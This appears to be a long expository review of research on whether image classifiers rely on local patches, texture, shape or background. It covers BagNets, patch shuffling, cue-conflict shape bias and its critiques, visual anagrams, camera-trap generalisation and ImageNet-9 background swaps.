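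Each vote belongs to one patch, so researchers can look up which patches decide an answer. Fingers in front of a greenish background count as strong evidence for "tench", a large freshwater fish, because anglers in the training photographs hold up their catch. The networks identify flamingos by their beaks and confuse them with storks. They identify grooms by where a suit meets a neck. They identify book jackets by lettering, so they make mistakes on T-shirts and websites. A BagNet and VGG-16 both labelled one picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the BagNet's strongest patches showed the green edges of sliced cucumber.

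Many of these patches show small contours, such as a beak or the rim of a cucumber slice, rather than textures. Brendel and Bethge note that much of the evidence lies along the shapes of objects. BagNets show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without an object's global shape, but the networks can still use local shape.

### Five loose wheels

Averaging separate votes has a consequence that other networks can be tested for. Write ℓ(x) for the score that a class receives on picture x, and let each δᵢ be a change to one part of the picture, such as painting over a wheel. If the changed parts are more than one patch width apart, then for a BagNet

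ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢδᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

The left side is the drop in the score when all the parts change at once, and the right side is the sum of the drops when they change one at a time. If hiding either wheel of a bicycle alone lowers the "bicycle" score by 2, then hiding both must lower it by 4. A network that can recognise a bicycle from either wheel might lose only 0.5 when one is hidden but 5 when both are, which violates the equation.

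Brendel and Bethge illustrate the equation with a picture containing only five loose wheels. A classifier of this kind would give the picture a higher bicycle score than a photograph of a whole bicycle, since each wheel adds the same amount whether or not it is attached to a frame. This is a thought experiment that they did not test.

They tested ordinary networks by dividing each picture into a grid and replacing every second square in every second row with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of the picture. They hid the squares one at a time and then all together, and calculated how closely the two sides of the equation correlated. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted, so the equation nearly held. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

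Three other comparisons tested whether ordinary networks behave like BagNets. The class scores of VGG-16 correlated with those of the 9-pixel BagNet at 0.70, the 17-pixel one at 0.79 and the 33-pixel one at 0.88. The networks also tended to do worse on the same classes. Both results are weak evidence that the networks classify images in the same way, because two accurate classifiers will usually give high scores to the same classes, and some classes are hard for almost any classifier.

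The remaining comparison tested whether the same parts of a picture matter to both. Brendel and Bethge used a BagNet to find the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the picture, and hid them from another network. They did the same with DeepLIFT, the best of four techniques that find important regions by using the tested network's own weights. The table gives the average probability that each network still assigned to its original answer:

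| Network | Squares chosen by the 17-pixel BagNet | Squares chosen by DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The BagNet had no access to the networks under test, yet the squares it selected mattered more to their predictions than those DeepLIFT chose. This is strong evidence that ordinary networks depend on the same small regions as the BagNet, but weaker evidence that they combine those regions in the same way. Hiding a bird's beak would probably hamper any classifier, including one that also uses the bird's outline.

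Brendel and Bethge conclude that deep networks improved on the older bag-of-features classifiers mostly through better tuning rather than a different strategy. This fits VGG-16, which lost little accuracy on texturised pictures, showed few interactions and was badly affected by the masks. It fits ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 less well. Both kept more than twice as much probability as VGG-16 when the same squares were hidden, and texturising fails for both their families. Brendel and Bethge themselves suggest that the stronger interactions in deep networks may explain this failure.

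BagNets reach 87.6% on ImageNet without any access to overall shape, so a high ImageNet score is not evidence that a network uses overall shape.

### Shuffling the patches of a transformer

Vision transformers allow a simpler experiment because they already cut the picture into square patches. They mix information between patches with an operation called self-attention. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) states that if the patches arrive in a different order, self-attention produces the same results in that different order. A transformer would therefore have no information about the arrangement if developers did not add it, usually with a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each patch's place in the grid.

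Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, shuffled the patches of ImageNet pictures and found that transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks. A transformer trained without position encodings tolerated shuffling even better and still classified normal pictures reasonably well. When the researchers blacked out a random half of each picture's patches, a small transformer was right 70% of the time, while a ResNet-50 of similar size was right 0.1% of the time.

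Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, tested a transformer that divides pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and was trained on about 14 million images. Its first answer was right for 84.1% of normal ImageNet pictures. When they cut the pictures into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffled the squares, its accuracy was still 57.8%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

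Part of this tolerance comes from the way the experimenters cut the picture. A 32-pixel square holds exactly four of the transformer's patches, so shuffling the squares moves the patches but leaves each one intact. Cuts between 24-pixel squares run through the middle of patches, and the transformer's accuracy fell to 32.9%, compared with 9.2% for a similar convolutional network. The smaller squares also break the object into more pieces, so the misaligned cuts may not explain the whole drop. Naseer and colleagues also found that accuracy peaked when the shuffled pieces lined up with the network's patches.

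Qin and colleagues describe the shuffled pictures as largely unrecognisable to people and treat human accuracy as close to guessing, but nobody measured it on these pictures or the texturised ones.

The features that survive shuffling are nearly enough on their own to classify ImageNet photographs, but they fall far short on drawings. A transformer trained only on shuffled pictures reached 79.1% accuracy on normal ones, five points below the usual figure. On a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, it scored 17 points lower than the normally trained network, losing close to half of that network's accuracy.

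However, a network can be accurate without this tolerance. Qin and colleagues trained the transformer with a penalty that pushed it to spread its probability evenly over all classes whenever a picture was shuffled. Its accuracy on shuffled pictures fell almost to chance. Its accuracy on normal pictures was 84.5%, compared with 84.4% without the penalty, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose slightly.

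The design of the position encoding also makes a large difference. *LieRE* (2024) compared several encodings on CIFAR-100, a collection of very small pictures in 100 classes:

| Position encoding | Normal pictures | Shuffled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard absolute encoding | 63.9% | 19.6% |
| VisionLlama RoPE | 65.5% | 29.7% |
| RoPE-Mixed | 68.8% | 17.1% |
| LieRE (64) | 70.0% | 10.8% |

In this table, the encoding with the highest accuracy on normal pictures also lost the most from shuffling. These networks all depended heavily on arrangement, unlike the larger ones of 2021. The studies used different pictures, patches and amounts of training data, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the encoding alone. But the results rule out the claim that transformers in general are unaffected by the order of patches.

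### Newer networks and newer kinds of shuffling

Conversational vision-language models usually contain an image network, which turns the picture into a sequence of tokens (lists of numbers), and a language model, which reads the tokens along with the question. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) shuffled the tokens of one such model, LLaVA 1.5, before they reached the language model, and accuracy on several question-answering tests fell only slightly. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shuffled the tokens belonging to an object and found no effect on whether the object was named correctly.

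In these experiments, the language model needed little information from the order of the tokens to name what was in the picture. This does not establish tolerance of scrambled pictures, because the image network had processed the intact picture first, so each token could already carry information about its surroundings before it was moved.

Convolutional networks can also learn to cope with shuffling on some tasks. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained ResNet-50 to identify which image generator had produced a picture. Networks trained and tested on shuffled pictures scored 99.43% with 32-pixel squares and 92.49% with 8-pixel squares. Each generator apparently leaves traces in the fine detail, so this task hardly depends on how the squares are arranged. Naming objects plausibly depends more on arrangement, and the result does not carry over to that task.

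A network that can recognise shuffled pictures may still use the arrangement of the parts when it is available. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, so that only their arrangement distinguishes the two. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The researchers made the pairs with an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At every step, they combined the change that would make the pieces look more like a wolf with the change that would make the rearranged pieces look more like an elephant.

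A network scores only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81, or 1.2%. A classifier that only adds up votes from the pieces must fail, because both pictures supply the same votes. As expected, BagNets, which classify this way, solved only 1.4 to 5.5% of the pairs, although their top prediction is correct on 41 to 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, depending on patch size. Their low scores also make it unlikely that networks can solve the pairs from the small contours that form where two pieces meet.

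The other 2025 results varied widely. ResNet-50 solved 16.7% of the pairs, and a transformer trained on labelled pictures solved 23.6%. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, solved 61.1%. SigLIP, which learns from captioned pictures much as CLIP does, solved 77.8%, and the best of the 86 models came close to people. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labelled pictures had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, at 75.0% and 76.4%. This is consistent with the evidence from BagNets that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model uses overall shape.

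Doshi and colleagues then tested which layers of DINOv2 use the arrangement. In one layer at a time, they let each patch exchange information only with patches within one or two steps of it. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the number of pairs DINOv2 solved. Blocking only the nearby patches hardly changed the score. The labelled transformer, which solved far fewer pairs, depended much less on distant patches.

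## Texture against shape in the same image

A network that can recognise an object from jumbled fragments may still use the object's overall shape when it is visible. Ordinary photographs cannot show whether it does, because a cat's outline and fur indicate the same class. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) therefore made images in which shape and texture indicate different classes.

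Many researchers had assumed that CNNs combine edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into whole objects, and so classify objects by shape. Others thought texture matters more. Geirhos and colleagues defined shape broadly, as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. They used "texture" in its usual sense of a pattern with uniform local statistics, so a wall of bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape.

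### Silhouettes and edge drawings

The simplest test is to remove the texture and check whether people and networks can still name the object. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 colour pictures of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. From these they made greyscale copies, solid black silhouettes, and edge drawings that keep only thin lines where the brightness changes abruptly. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category, such as animal skin or many bottles side by side. They tested four CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and five to ten people on each set. The colour and texture sets contained only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so that a later failure on a combined picture could not be due to a network being unable to recognise one of the original pictures.

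People and networks recognised almost all the colour, greyscale and texture pictures. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings.

The texture view predicts this result, but so does the networks' general trouble with unfamiliar pictures. Mild noise halved VGG-16's accuracy even though it leaves an object's shape intact. The four networks had trained on photographs, not on black cut-outs or line drawings. A network that used shape in photographs might fail on drawings only because they look so unlike its training images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this confound. To avoid it, they needed pictures with the fine detail of photographs but conflicting shape and texture cues.

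### A cat with elephant skin

They made these pictures with style transfer, an extension of the texture synthesis described earlier. Besides matching the Gram matrices of a texture picture, the new picture must also reproduce a network's responses to an object picture, position by position:

penalty = α × (difference from the object picture's feature maps) + β × (difference from the texture picture's Gram matrices)

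The constants α and β set the balance between the targets. Feature maps record where each response occurred, so the cat's contours stay in place, but Gram matrices discard positions, so the elephant skin can appear anywhere in the picture.

Geirhos and colleagues made five pictures for every pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, which gave 1,280 images. In 80 of them the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, and the analysis left these out. Ten people saw the images under the same brief display as in the distortion experiments and answered by clicking on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that no answer was right or wrong. The score counts only answers that name one of the two cues:

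shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three predictions was a kind of cat. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photo collection, showed a similar bias toward texture, so the bias is not specific to ImageNet. Training on photographs repainted in random styles raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%, so the network's design does not force it to rely on texture either.

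The shape-bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 400 others has a shape bias of 25%, the same as one that gives 50 shape answers, 150 texture answers and 1,000 others. This omission matters because Geirhos and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

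Two further groups of ten people saw the same images. The group told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly like the original group. The group told to ignore the shape and name the texture still gave a large share of shape answers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people use shape by default and find it extremely difficult to ignore.

People may also have had trouble recognising the textures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. People had recognised nearly all the texture pictures when these were shown alone, so either the style transfer or the competing shape made the textures harder to identify. The 95.9% then reflects both which cue people prefer and how well they could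 recognise each one.

### What the texture cue contains

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer copies colours and small contours as well as surface pattern, so a texture made of clocks includes their rims and hands. A network that answers "clock" may have recognised a small clock by its shape, but its answer counts as a texture answer.

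Kim and colleagues looked for this kind of leakage by measuring how often various models recognised each category from the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, and from silhouettes and edge drawings, then correlating the results. Categories whose shapes were easy to recognise in cue-conflict images tended to be easy in edge drawings too, but not in silhouettes, which suggests that style transfer preserves contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the textures also correlated somewhat with accuracy on the shape-only pictures. This is only weak evidence of leakage, because a category that networks know well might be easy in every format.

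Burgert and colleagues also point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object. If the object covers 40% of the picture, a classifier that adds up votes from small patches gets the other 60% of its votes from patches that contain only texture. It would choose the texture category even if every patch on the object counted toward the shape category.

Doshi and colleagues measured the effect of the background directly by testing 86 models on cue-conflict images with the texture removed outside the object's outline. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially, although the models and shapes were unchanged. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as that from training on repainted photographs. The study's measure of shape bias corrects for how well each model recognises shapes, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 22.1% for ResNet-50. Still, the rise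 shows that part of the measured preference for texture comes from the amount of texture in the picture.

In a 2018 control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut texture pictures to the outline of an object from another category and left the rest white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these cut-outs than on the style-transfer images, while people again mostly chose the shape. The cut-outs also lack the contours inside the object, so the background is not the only difference between the two sets of images, and Geirhos and colleagues considered the cut-outs harder to interpret.

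Burgert and colleagues' remaining objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have prompted them to match shapes. The groups with special instructions presumably used the same screen, so their answers don't rule this out. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in their own experiment, but its pictures had no conflicting cues, so the size of the effect remains unknown. It would have to be very large to explain a difference of more than 50 percentage points between people and AlexNet.

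### What the ratio hides

Shape bias is the number of images on which a model names the shape, divided by the number on which it names either the shape or the texture. Kim and colleagues show that this ratio says little about how well the model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%, the same as a model that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. A rise in shape bias can therefore mean that a network has become better at recognising shapes, or just worse at recognising textures.

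They also object to the restricted list of answers. An ImageNet network has 1,000 classes, but the analysis accepts only the 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, the analysis records "cat" because rabbits are not on the list. The network may then get credit for a cue it may not have recognised.

Over all labels, according to Kim and colleagues, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape on 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The implied shape share is

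all labels: 4 / (4 + 21) = 16%

restricted labels: 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%

In these combined figures, the choice of labels more than doubles the apparent use of shape, but it changes the scores of individual networks in the same study by only a few percentage points. ResNet-50 rises from 19% to 22%. The largest rise among the 14 CNNs is AlexNet's, from 20% to 26%, and InceptionV3 falls from 56% to 50%. The combined share is a weighted average of the individual shares. Since 13 of the 14 networks score below 30% on the restricted list, it could reach 40% only if InceptionV3 supplied more than half of all the counted answers. That is hardly possible, so the individual scores are the better guide to the effect.

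The restriction is also justified because people had to choose from the same 16 categories and could not answer "rabbit" even if an image looked like one to them. A shared list is reasonable for comparing networks with people, while the full list gives a better idea of what a network would output in normal use. Most CNNs favour texture on either list. The ratio discards answers that name neither cue, which on average made up about half of the answers with restricted labels and three quarters over all labels.

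Shape-bias scores for the same network also vary between studies. Kim and colleagues reproduced ResNet-50's 22% but obtained 26% for AlexNet and 11% for VGG-16, compared with 42.9% and 17.2% in the 2018 study. The two teams may have used separately trained copies of these networks. A ten-point gap between two published scores may therefore have little to do with the networks' designs.

### Removing one cue at a time

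When the texture and shape in an image belong to different classes, a network might follow the texture because there is more of it, yet still classify ordinary photographs well without their texture. Burgert and colleagues therefore distinguish preference for a cue from reliance on it. They measure reliance by weakening one cue and recording how much accuracy remains.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

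- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur or grass but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.
- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a grid of three by three squares and shuffled them.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they shuffled a grid of six by six squares.

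Twenty people took part, and each saw any given photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second. They could also answer "not clear". The table gives the percentage of accuracy on the original photographs that each observer kept:

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
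| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about as much accuracy when texture was smoothed as when global shape was disrupted, and lost most of its accuracy only when the squares became small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. This dependence is not inherent in the design, since the same ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much accuracy when trained with a modern recipe.

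The comparison between texture and shape is uneven because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues scored texture by fine detail and local variation in brightness, and shape by how well edges survived. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture score, while the six-by-six shuffle left only 18% of the shape score. ResNet-50's 80% therefore came from images that had lost about half their texture, and its 28% from images that had lost most of their shape.

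Results on other kinds of images partly resolve this worry. The same filter substantially reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues trained on aerial photographs, where classes such as fields have distinctive surface patterns. The filter is evidently strong enough to reveal a reliance on texture in some networks. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

The choice of photographs also affects the results. Most were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which probably contain several clear cues at once. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 lost an average of 76% of its accuracy after the six-by-six shuffle and 38%, instead of 20%, after smoothing. The larger loss from smoothing may be because similar breeds and species differ in fine detail. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. ResNet-50 relied unusually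 little on local shape for some classes, including zebra, corn and stone wall.

Removing one cue at a time can also understate how much a network relies on it. If either the fur or the outline is enough to identify a cat, removing one of them doesn't reduce accuracy, even though the network needs at least one. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed cues in pairs. Networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and almost completely failed with only colour. This supports their ranking, although the alterations still differed in strength.

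### False edges and broken windows

Shuffling moves the parts of an object, but it also places unrelated pieces side by side, creating straight edges that were not in the photograph. A three-by-three grid has four of these lines across the picture and a six-by-six grid has ten, so the finer shuffle, which disrupts local shape, also adds more false edges.

Burgert and colleagues tested the lines on their own. They shuffled a picture, copied the two-pixel strips along the seams, and laid these over the unshuffled original. The table gives the networks' scores, where 1 would be perfect:

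| Network | 4×4, lines only | 4×4, shuffled | 8×8, lines only | 8×8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.809 | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.069 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.554 | 0.344 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.957 | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

As Burgert and colleagues say, the false edges cannot explain the whole effect, because shuffling always did more damage than the lines alone. But on the eight-by-eight grid, the lines accounted for about half of the basic ResNet-50's drop and about two thirds of the modern one's. The strips also interrupt some real contours, so the false edges may account for slightly less than that. The control did not cover the six-by-six grid used in the main experiment, so it is unknown how much of the fall to 28% came from false edges.

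This weakens the comparison with people, who may find it easier to ignore a grid of lines. Burgert and colleagues report no human scores for the lines alone. It also makes the benefit of modern training harder to interpret, because that training often includes pasting pieces of one photograph into another or blanking out rectangles. Both techniques expose networks to false edges during training, and Burgert and colleagues list the resemblance to their test images as a limitation.

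A simple calculation raises a different problem. Imagine a classifier that works like a BagNet, adding up votes from windows of 33 by 33 pixels and ignoring their arrangement. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the squares of a six-by-six grid measure about 37 pixels. A window fits inside one square at only 5 of 37 positions in each direction, so the share of windows that shuffling leaves intact is

(5/37)² ≈ 2%

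The squares of a three-by-three grid measure about 75 pixels, and the share is

(43/75)² ≈ 33%

The six-by-six shuffle would disrupt nearly every vote, even though this classifier ignores how its windows are arranged. With the larger squares, a third of the votes would be unaffected. One might therefore expect a sharp drop between the two grids, like ResNet-50's from 83% to 28%, from a network that mostly adds up evidence from small regions. Such a drop does not show that the network uses contours over longer distances.

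### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues tested shape and texture with separate pictures instead of combining conflicting cues in one image. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Each category has 300 pictures. For the shape categories, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. For the texture categories, it cuts patches of several sizes from inside the object and rearranges them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

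The score considers all of a network's labels and gives partial credit for near misses. If the correct label has rank r in the network's list of answers, the picture earns 1/r, and the sensitivity to a cue is the average over N pictures:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

A network that ranks the correct label first, second and hundredth on three pictures has a sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.50. The table compares these scores with shape bias on the older images, as Kim and colleagues measured it:

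| Network | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, a modern training recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 6% | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes designed to fool the network, more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias but made the network worse at recognising both shape and texture. The modern recipe greatly increased shape sensitivity but did not increase shape bias. The BagNet's low shape score is reassuring about the test, because this network has no access to overall shape.

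Kim and colleagues tested 32 ResNet-50s that differed in their training. The models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Earlier results on the older images were contradictory, since more accurate models tended to prefer texture when only the training varied but shape when the design varied. A score that forces one cue to fall whenever the other rises will miss any simultaneous improvement on both.

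REFINED-BIAS has the same confound as the edge drawings of 2018, because its shape pictures are white lines on black and look no more like photographs. Kim and colleagues reply that CNNs ranked the correct label first on 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. The networks can therefore classify many of the pictures, but unfamiliarity could still lower the shape scores. The two cues also come from different categories, so ResNet-50's nearly equal scores compare its performance on different objects, such as hourglasses and strawberries. The scores don't show which cue the network would follow if one picture contained both.

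The evidence for the benchmark's validity is also partly circular. Kim and colleagues predicted that certain kinds of training should increase the preference for shape. The benchmark showed these increases and the cue-removal method did not, which they took as evidence for the benchmark and against the cue-removal method. But the benchmarks are meant to test, among other things, whether such training makes networks use shape. When Kim and colleagues added categories without a distinctive shape or texture, the predicted increases were no longer statistically significant.

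### The arrangement of the whole object

The test with visual anagrams, the pairs of pictures made from the same 16 pieces, uses neither the ratio nor a competing texture, so a network cannot raise its score by becoming worse at recognising texture. Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between anagram scores and shape bias across their 86 models, which means that each measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

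Adversarial training increased shape bias but left anagram scores unchanged, which matches the result on REFINED-BIAS. The two tests gave different results for training on repainted photographs. Kim and colleagues found that adding them to the training set raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.73, whereas Doshi and colleagues found little or no effect on anagram scores. A network could improve on line drawings by learning their small contours without the overall form, but it can improve on anagrams only by becoming more sensitive to how the pieces are arranged.

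The anagrams also have a distinctive style, because the image generator was told to make paintings in black paint on a grey background. ImageNet-trained networks may fail on some of them because of the style, while models trained on more varied pictures have an advantage. Doshi and colleagues also measured how similarly each layer of a network represents two pictures. Style is less of a concern in this comparison because all the pictures share it. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces remained more alike than two wolves made from different pieces, up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, which solved 77.8% of the pairs, the two wolves became more alike in the later layers, and sharing pieces eventually made no difference.

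Anagram scores also correlated more strongly than shape bias with results on other tests. The correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81 for anagram scores and 0.62 for shape bias. The correlation with a tendency to use the object instead of the background was 0.76 for anagram scores and 0.32 for shape bias. The models differ in many ways, so these correlations do not show that learning to use the arrangement would make a network more robust.

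### A clock's rim as texture and as shape

Despite the criticism, the evidence still shows that ordinary ImageNet-trained CNNs prefer texture when it conflicts with shape and rely on local structure, though both findings are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. The texture preference is reproducible, and for ResNet-50 it hardly depends on the list of labels, but its size depends on how much of the picture the texture covers. The preference also includes everything else that style transfer copies, such as colours and small contours.

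Several methods with different faults support the view that classifiers rely on local structure. BagNets do well with small patches, while ResNet-50 solves few anagrams and tolerates shuffled large squares much better than shuffled small ones. Fine surface detail seems less important than the word "texture" implies, because ResNet-50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy on the 16 categories when that detail was smoothed away.

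Much of the remaining dispute is about terminology, because one network with one decision rule could be called texture-biased in one experiment and reliant on local shape in another. In a cue-conflict image, the rim of a small clock is part of the texture, so a network that responds to it counts as biased towards texture. In the cue-removal experiment, the filter preserves the same rim and the shuffle can cut through it, so a network that responds to it counts as relying on local shape.

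## Backgrounds and surroundings

In an ordinary photograph, much of the evidence about an object's class lies outside the object. Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of cows, 90 of them on grass, and 100 pictures of camels, 10 of them on grass. A rule that labels every picture with grass "cow" and every other picture "camel" is right on 180 of the 200 pictures without using the animal. Training can therefore strengthen the link between grass and "cow", and an in-distribution test does not expose the problem because most cows in the test pictures also stand on grass.

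*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrated the effect of background with three pictures labelled by Clarifai, a commercial service. Clarifai labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside picture, the top five included "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are too few to show how common such errors are, so the researchers then used photographs from cameras that record the same scene for months.

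### Familiar and new camera locations

Biologists leave camera traps in the wild, where an animal's heat or movement triggers them. The camera never moves, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses or frames the subject. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, showing 15 kinds of animal. They took a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures from ten locations on even-numbered days. They then tested it on odd-numbered days at the same ten locations and on pictures from nine new ones. The table gives its accuracy:

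| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 91.9% | 80.4% |

The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the drop. Besides background, locations differ in lighting and camera type, and some cameras use an infrared flash while others use a white one. Cropping, which removes most of the background, halved the gap from 22 to 11 percentage points, though some of that improvement may come from enlarging the animal. The gap that remained with little background in view suggests that the network had also adapted to how animals look through particular cameras.

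Adding more pictures from the same locations barely improved accuracy at new ones. When pictures were cropped to the animal, using all the training pictures from each location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new locations by less than three points. Beery and colleagues estimate that a network needs about 20 times as many examples of a species to do as well at new locations as at familiar ones. This estimate is very rough, because the lines they fitted explain only about a quarter of the variation between species.

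Networks that only had to find the animals, not name them, were affected less: their score on a standard measure of detection fell from about 77% to 71%. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore proposed using a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures. They warn that accuracy sometimes falls sharply in a new region, where both species and backgrounds are unfamiliar.

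### Recombining objects and backgrounds

To change the background and nothing else, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut ImageNet pictures apart. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. For some versions they used the rectangles that ImageNet's makers had drawn around objects, and for others a program that traces the object's outline. The collection, called ImageNet-9, has these versions:

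| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | replaced by a black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | replaced by a rectangle of repeated background | unchanged |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class |
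| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in the list |

No-FG images are a weak test of the background alone, because the black area still shows the object's silhouette. Only-BG-T images remove both the object and its outline, although the size and position of the rectangle that replaces the object may still be visible.

Xiao and colleagues measure dependence on the background with the background gap:

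background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original pictures would be misleading, because cutting and pasting does damage of its own. Both mixed versions have pasted edges, so these largely cancel out in the subtraction. The table gives results for two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on pictures from the nine classes:

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
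|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks have almost the same accuracy as each other, both on original pictures and on random backgrounds. The second has a larger gap mainly because it benefits more from a suitable background. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the number of classes or training pictures could explain the difference, and found no evidence for either.

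Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have smaller gaps, meaning that misleading backgrounds reduced their accuracy less, but they also tended to do better when they had only the background. Networks trained only on backgrounds correctly classified about 40 to 50% of complete photographs, compared with 11% for guessing.

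Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would mislead the network. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made it name the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background did this to 52% of the objects that were not insects. Randomly chosen backgrounds did far less harm, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy by 6 or 14 points.

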